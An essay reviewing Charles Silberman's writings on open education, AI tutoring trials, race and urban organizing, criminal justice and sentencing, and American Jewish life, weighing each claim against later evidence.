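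Rose Giaconia and Larry Hedges reviewed about 150 studies in *Identifying Features of Effective Open Education* (1982). On average, open classrooms made almost no difference to achievement. They improved attitudes to school by about 0.2 standard deviations, and creativity, independence and cooperation by about 0.3, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Many of the studies were small, and tests of creativity are less reliable than tests of arithmetic. Still, the results are very close to what Shanker said Silberman had claimed, that children would do no worse in their skills and would gain in other ways.

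### What became of the movement

By the time the review appeared, few people were still arguing for open classrooms. Bradley dates the movement's popularity from 1967 to about 1975. Government money and several colleges of education had helped it spread. Architects designed "open space" schools without interior walls, but this design had little to do with the teaching. Many teachers disliked the buildings and divided them into rooms with bookcases. Roland Barth, who ran open schools in Connecticut and Massachusetts, lost one of his jobs after the faculty split over the method. He later said that its supporters had exaggerated the failings of traditional classrooms and neglected to evaluate children's work.

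Falling test scores ended the open classroom movement. Publicity about the scores in the late 1970s strengthened the backlash, according to American Heritage's *Public Schools and Public Mood*. Open classrooms can hardly have caused the decline, since very few schools had adopted them. Parts of the method have lasted. Many primary classrooms now have book corners and materials for children to handle, and pupils write much more than they did in 1970.

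### The 1966 forecast and AI tutors

Computers had not transformed teaching by 1981, the latest end of Silberman's ten to fifteen years. In the mid-2000s the U.S. Department of Education commissioned a large randomized trial of the most widely used teaching software. *The Unmet Promise of Education Technology* (Slavin, 2011) reports that students who used it scored virtually the same as those who did not. Chatbots have since removed the old hardware problems with speech and essays, and some of the first trials are encouraging. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. However, these were able students, and the researchers tested them immediately after only two lessons.

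*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others with a version that had teachers' notes on common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Both groups did much better than the control group during practice. On an exam without the chatbot, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 percent worse than the control group, while those who had used the hinting version did about the same. The students who did worse did not realize that the chatbot had hurt their learning. The two versions used the same technology but differed in the guidance teachers had provided on instruction, the area where Silberman had seen the main obstacle in 1966. Newer models are much stronger, but one that gives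 students the answer could do the same damage.

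## Race, crime and the place of minorities in American life

Silberman had been writing about failing schools since his first book, *Crisis in Black and White* (1964), which discussed them as part of an argument about black neighborhoods in northern cities. He hoped the book would "offend and anger" readers of both races, as he wrote in its opening paragraph, which Goodwyn (1965) quoted in *After the Prologue, A Failure of Will*. He told white readers that the North was also racist, if less openly than the South, and black readers that civil rights laws would not be enough because they dealt only with discrimination by whites.

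### Slavery and the immigrant comparison

Some scholars expected the problem to resolve itself over time. The University of Chicago sociologist Philip Hauser and the Harvard historian Oscar Handlin thought black migrants to the cities faced much the same difficulties as earlier immigrants. Those immigrants had usually started out poor, with high crime rates, and the cities had gradually absorbed them.

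Silberman thought the comparison between black Americans and immigrants was far too comfortable. As Schwartz (1964) explained in a review with the same title as Silberman's book, *Crisis in Black and White*, he granted that some of the problems were the same, but argued that no immigrant group had come through centuries of slavery and subordination, and that black Americans could not lose their color as immigrants' children lost their accents.

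To explain the damage, Silberman drew on the historian Stanley Elkins's *Slavery* (1959), which compared plantations with Nazi concentration camps. In both, Elkins argued, those in charge had complete power over people who had nobody else to turn to, and many of these people became childlike and dependent. He concluded that the docile "Sambo" of southern legend was partly real, but that slavery had produced him and slaveholders then cited him as proof that slaves were fit for nothing else. Silberman extended the argument to the present, writing in 1964 that many black Americans still suffered from self-hatred, which led to apathy.

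In an essay in *The New York Review of Books* that October, a critic explained that Silberman meant an inferiority created by history, not an inborn one. The critic was probably the novelist Robert Penn Warren, who made some of the same arguments in *Who Speaks for the Negro?* the next year. The critic praised the book but complained that Silberman had avoided the subject of race itself, arguing that even if race is a superstition, hundreds of millions of people believe in it, and discussing black identity does not make them stop.

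The civil rights movement was hard to reconcile with a theory of black apathy. In New South's *A Year's Books* (1964), a white southerner called Silberman's book excellent but asked, "where are these emotionally crippled black folks they're talking about?" The black southerners the reviewer knew seemed well ahead of resisting whites in reason, pride and generosity. One person's acquaintances are weak evidence, but if slavery and segregation had crippled people's personalities, a mass movement would have been least likely in the Deep South. Martin Luther King Jr.'s view was closer to Silberman's. He wrote that the slave system had left black people emotionally defenseless, and that protest had given them a sense of being somebody.

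Historians later rejected most of Elkins's thesis. In *The Slave Community* (1972), John Blassingame used the autobiographies of former slaves, which Elkins had largely ignored, and found many kinds of personality among slaves. They often acted docile in front of the master but behaved differently in their own quarters, where they had families, religion and leaders. Herbert Gutman, in *The Black Family in Slavery and Freedom* (1976), found that many slave couples stayed together for decades unless an owner or death separated them, and that most black households after emancipation had two parents. Gutman's findings undercut Silberman's claim that the weaknesses he saw in black families came directly from slavery.

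Silberman also had an argument against the immigrant comparison that didn't depend on Elkins. He pointed out that most people found jobs through a friend or relative, and that few black workers had relatives in anything but menial jobs at large companies. Exclusion of this kind can last for generations without damaging anyone's personality. In 2022 the median black household's income was still only about 65 percent of the median white household's, so Hauser and Handlin were too optimistic.

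### Power and the Woodlawn Organization

Silberman reasoned that if dependence was the problem, charity would make it worse. He called the usual programs "welfare colonialism" because whites and a few unrepresentative black leaders planned them without consulting the people they were meant to help. He listed the institutions represented on the board of the Ford Foundation's program in New Haven, from Yale to the mayor's office, and said the board had everybody "except the people being planned for".

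Silberman's alternative was The Woodlawn Organization in Chicago. Its organizer, Saul Alinsky, held that power comes from money or numbers, and Woodlawn had no money. Alinsky entered a neighborhood only if a cross-section of its residents invited him, and he usually insisted that they pay for the organization themselves within three years. He started with small fights he could win. In the "Square Deal" campaign, the organization publicized short weights and false totals at local shops, and most of the offending merchants quickly agreed to stop. Rent strikes came next, and later 46 busloads of residents went to City Hall to register to vote.

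Silberman thought what residents won mattered less than the fact "that they are winning it". His own explanation for their earlier apathy is better than the one he took from Elkins. Slum dwellers, he wrote, have a good deal to lose. An official could cut off a relief check, take away a patronage job or send a son on probation back to jail, so keeping quiet was "a realistic response to a hostile environment". People who are apathetic for this reason will act once they see a reasonable chance of success, as Woodlawn's residents did.

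Silberman said it would be "inane" to call Woodlawn a model community, and it did not become one. In 1967 its community organization received a federal grant of about $900,000 to train gang members for jobs, but the project collapsed the next year amid a Senate investigation. Landlords abandoned buildings, fires destroyed many of them, and the population fell from about 81,000 in 1960 to about 36,000 in 1980. Alinsky's methods worked against opponents who could give residents what they asked for, such as a grocer who could fix his scales, but no landlord or alderman could bring back the factories that were leaving Chicago.

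### Schools and jobs

Silberman wanted integration, which he called the greatest moral imperative of the time, but he doubted that seating black children next to white ones would teach them to read. Schools taught as if every child arrived with the vocabulary and habits of a middle-class home. A poor child who lacked these would be just as lost in a mixed classroom and might feel more inferior there. He wanted nursery schools like those of the psychologist Martin Deutsch, and wanted cities to raise slum schools to the level of their best ones. He was impatient with leaders who rejected anything short of full desegregation.

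The evidence since then is mixed. In 1966 a large federal survey led by the sociologist James Coleman found that, after accounting for family background, test scores had little connection with a school's facilities and more with the backgrounds of a child's classmates. This favored mixing pupils over improving segregated schools. The economist Rucker Johnson later followed children whose districts desegregated under court orders. Black children who spent more years in desegregated schools stayed in school longer and earned more as adults, but spending per pupil had also risen and classes had shrunk. Silberman was right that children needed better schools, but he underestimated how much integration would help provide them.

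Silberman was more radical on jobs. He argued that employers who hired strictly on merit would keep choosing whites, because black applicants had never had the chance to qualify, so companies should "hire unqualified Negroes" and "train them on the job". Schwartz agreed, comparing such preferences to the advantages veterans already had in government hiring. Tom Kahn, a writer on the left, objected that preferences could do little in a shrinking labor market and would divide black workers from white ones. Silberman had less reason to worry about this objection because he did not expect automation to shrink the labor market.

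### Black writers and the white expert

In 1964 Silberman sat on a panel at Town Hall in New York with two other white liberals and six black writers and actors. The Village Voice's *Mugging the White Liberal* (1964), a hostile account, compared the liberals to goldfish in a shark tank. The novelist Paule Marshall said there was no point in seeking their help. Others accused liberals of using money to make black organizations less militant, which was close to Silberman's own complaint about foundations. One of the angriest speakers was John Oliver Killens, whom Silberman had quoted in the book on how it felt to count for nothing. Judging from the report, the panel attacked white liberals in general and hardly discussed Silberman's writing.

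Ralph Ellison, another writer he had quoted, made a more careful objection. Ellison said that white liberals with little firsthand knowledge presumed to interpret black life and got ahead by writing about an "abstract sociological 'Negro'". Randall Kennedy repeated this in *Speaking for Blacks*, an essay he wrote as a law student in about 1979, and added that publishers had passed over black scholars in favor of well-connected white writers. Neither man was writing about Silberman, though Silberman, a Fortune editor with a Random House contract, was certainly well connected. Ellison's description fits the chapters that rely on Elkins, but not the reporting from Woodlawn, where residents explain in their own words what had changed.

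Other black readers found the book useful. In 1967 Stokely Carmichael (later Kwame Ture) and Charles Hamilton quoted it in *Black Power*. They too wanted black people to organize for themselves before looking for allies.

### Race and violent crime

Silberman returned to race in *Criminal Violence, Criminal Justice* (1978), which took him six years and was done with money from the Ford Foundation, which he had earlier criticized. An American's chance of being the victim of a major violent crime had nearly tripled between 1960 and 1976. He argued that the country was returning to its normal level of violence after the unusually peaceful 1940s and 1950s, when most of his older readers had formed their idea of what was normal.

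Black Americans, about an eighth of the population, made up 60 percent of those arrested for robbery in 1976 and about half of those arrested for murder and rape, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Thinking About Crime* (1978). Silberman thought liberals avoided the subject out of a subtle racism of their own. Marjorie Brown Roy, a research director in Boston's probation service, objected that police patrolled black neighborhoods more heavily and so arrested more people there. The law professor Graham Hughes, who had reviewed Silberman's book, replied that the police were probably there because of the crime.

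In a study from the same year, the criminologist Michael Hindelang compared arrests with a national survey that asked victims to describe their attackers. For robbery, the black share was about 62 percent in both. For assault and rape, it was clearly higher in arrests than in victims' descriptions. Roy was partly right about those crimes, but policing cannot explain most of the racial difference in arrests.

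Silberman argued that poverty could not fully explain the high rate of violent crime among Black Americans, because Puerto Ricans in New York and Mexican Americans in Texas were at least as poor and committed far less of it. Latzer (2018), in the opinion essay *Race, Crime, and Culture*, notes very high rates among some Hispanic groups, so the contrast may not hold everywhere. Silberman looked instead to history. He argued that whites had used violence to maintain slavery and then segregation, while Black Americans had long expressed their anger in fantasy, and respected figures in mixed-income neighborhoods had kept it in check. In his account, successful families moved away as discrimination eased, and the young men who remained discovered that they could frighten whites.

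Silberman, who had traced apathy to slavery in 1964, now traced rage to it as well. The two claims may be consistent, since the Woodlawn chapter had already described resentments waiting to break out, but a cause that explains both passivity and violence is hard to test. Slavery also cannot explain when violent crime rose and fell. Silberman expected street crime to keep growing, and it did until 1991. The national rate of violent crime then fell by about half over the next quarter century, even though nobody had carried out the attack on poverty that he recommended. Keating had doubted that ending poverty would end the hatred.

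Silberman did not think that explaining violence excused it. He wrote that treating black offenders as unable to make moral decisions was "racism of the most virulent sort".

### The case against uniform sentencing

In the 1970s, both liberal and conservative reformers wanted to take discretion away from judges, liberals because they thought sentencing was unfair and conservatives because they thought it was soft. Silberman considered both charges exaggerated. By his calculation, courts locked up 40 percent of adults arrested for serious crimes and 58 percent of those convicted. Prosecutors usually dropped cases because the evidence was weak or they doubted that the defendant was guilty. Sentences for the same offense differed partly because judges considered the circumstances of the crime, such as how badly the victim was hurt. The courts' real failing was that they were so shabby and disorganized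 that nobody who passed through them believed they were just.

Silberman also expected uniform sentences to backfire. If legislators took discretion from judges, prosecutors would gain it, since they chose the charge. The new sentences would also crowd the jails. He preferred "untidiness" to an "antiseptically neat" system when people's liberty was at stake, although he was willing to give judges guidelines.

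Keating thought Silberman trusted prosecutors too much, and found the best example in Silberman's own book. A Kentucky prosecutor offered Paul Hayes, who had forged a check for $88.30, five years in prison if he pleaded guilty. Hayes insisted on a trial, so the prosecutor charged him as a habitual offender, and he got a mandatory life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 1978.

Silberman's warning was accurate. In 1984 Congress passed a law for binding federal sentencing guidelines, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Congress added long mandatory sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and many states passed similar laws. Prosecutors could now threaten a defendant with a sentence that no judge could reduce. State and federal prisons held about 300,000 people in 1978 and 1.6 million in 2009. Crime explains some of this growth, but a National Research Council panel concluded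 in 2014 that most of it came from decisions to imprison more offenders and keep them longer.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Silberman argued that a high chance of punishment deters crime better than a harsh punishment does. Suppose robbers in one city have a 10 percent chance of getting ten years in prison, and robbers in another have a 50 percent chance of getting two years. The expected penalty is one year in both cities (0.1 × 10 and 0.5 × 2). A robber who cared only about this average would be equally deterred in either city, but Silberman would expect less robbery in the second.

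One reason is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose a robber minds each further year in prison only 80 percent as much as the year before. If the first year counts as 1, a ten-year sentence counts as about 4.5, and a 10 percent chance of it counts as 0.45. A two-year sentence counts as 1.8, and a 50 percent chance of it counts as 0.9. The shorter, likelier sentence deters him twice as much, though both average one year in prison. This fits Silberman's description of young criminals, who had learned from poverty that they would usually lose any pleasure they put off.

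Researchers had already compared the certainty and severity of punishment statistically, as Smith (1972) did in *Punishment*. Some reference works credit Silberman with econometric work of his own, perhaps through confusion with the sociologist Matthew Silberman, who published a statistical study of deterrence in 1976.

The principle has held up well, with one refinement. In *Deterrence* (2017), Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the certainty or severity of the punishment that follows. David Lee and Justin McCrary's findings from Florida support him on severity. Young offenders there faced much harsher sentences from the day they turned 18, but their offending fell by only about 2 percent.

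There is weaker evidence that guaranteeing punishment after capture reduces crime. In Hawaii, judges began to jail people on probation for a few days every time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment, and in a randomized trial new arrests fell by more than half. When researchers repeated the experiment in four other states, the policy made no clear difference to new arrests.

Silberman was less successful on how to catch more offenders. He doubted that extra police would help, partly because of an experiment in Kansas City in the early 1970s. The police stopped routine patrols in some areas and at least doubled them in others, and crime hardly changed. Later studies have found that concentrating patrols on the few blocks with the most crime does reduce it, and that cities that hire more officers have fewer murders. His other suggestion, which is still good advice, was that police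 should win residents' trust, because most arrests depend on a victim or witness who can name the offender.

### James Q. Wilson's case for prison

The political scientist James Q. Wilson had published the main case against Silberman's approach three years earlier, in *Thinking About Crime* (1975). Wilson argued that even if poverty and racism cause crime, a government should not necessarily fight crime by attacking them. The Wilson Quarterly summarized his objection as a charge of "confusing causal analysis with policy analysis". In his view, nobody knows how to cure those ills quickly, but a government can build prisons. Locking up a robber who commits ten robberies a year prevents him from committing them on the street, whether or not his sentence deters anyone else. Wilson cited an estimate that serious crime would fall by two-thirds if everyone convicted of a serious offense served three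 years.

Wilson also favored certain punishment over very long sentences, so the two men disagreed less about deterrence than about how many offenders were escaping prison. Silberman thought the courts already punished most of those who deserved it and so had little room to improve.

The prison boom tested Wilson's claim, though sentences were often much longer than he had wanted. The economist Steven Levitt attributed about a third of the 1990s fall in crime to the growth in imprisonment. The 2014 panel thought the effect was probably small. Both estimates are far below two-thirds, even though the number of prisoners had multiplied by five. This is partly because most robbers stop robbing in their thirties or earlier, so the later years of a long sentence prevent little crime. Wilson was right that crime could fall a long way without an end to poverty, but Silberman was closer to the truth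 about how little the extra prison time would achieve.

### A Certain People

Silberman's last book, *A Certain People* (1985), told an immigrant success story of the kind he had refused to predict for black Americans. It argued that American Jews no longer had to choose between acceptance and Jewishness. Jews now ran major universities and large corporations that had once kept them out, and young Jews were not drifting away as their parents had feared. He pointed to the havurah movement, in which small groups met to pray and study without a conventional synagogue.

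Steven Bayme of the American Jewish Committee told the New York Jewish Week, for an obituary carried by JTA, that the book surprised people who expected a third "crisis" from Silberman. The newspaper's original reviewer had asked why, if things were so good, Silberman was "working so hard" to convince everyone. Critics thought he played down antisemitism and assimilation, especially intermarriage. He estimated that about a quarter of Jews married non-Jews, and he expected many of those couples to raise Jewish children.

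Five years later the National Jewish Population Survey reported that 52 percent of Jews who had married since 1985 had married non-Jews. The figure alarmed Jewish organizations, and many people thought it refuted Silberman. The figure was too high because it included people of Jewish birth who had grown up in another religion or since joined one. The organizers of the next survey, in 2000–01, recalculated it as 43 percent. That was still far above his estimate, and the rate kept rising. In the Pew Research Center's 2020 survey, 61 percent of Jews who had married since 2010 had a non-Jewish spouse. Among the non-Orthodox, the share was 72 percent.

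But intermarriage does not by itself shrink a population. Suppose 100 Jews marry, 40 of them to one another and 60 to non-Jews, and every couple has two children. The 20 Jewish couples have 40 children and the 60 mixed couples have 120. The next generation will also include 100 Jews if half of the mixed couples' children are Jewish, and that threshold is the same at any rate of intermarriage. In Pew's survey, 47 percent of adults under 50 with one Jewish parent were Jewish, compared with 21 percent of older ones. Silberman badly underestimated intermarriage, but he was nearly right that it would not make American Jews disappear. Small families are a greater threat to their numbers, since non-Orthodox Jews in middle age had an average of only 1.4 children.

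Silberman's confidence about antisemitism looks less justified since 2018, when a gunman killed eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Three-quarters of Jews surveyed by Pew said there was more antisemitism than five years before. The religious revival was also narrower than he had hoped. Among Jews under 30, 17 percent were Orthodox and 40 percent had no religion. That left a shrinking share for the liberal congregations and havurot where Silberman had found evidence of renewal.
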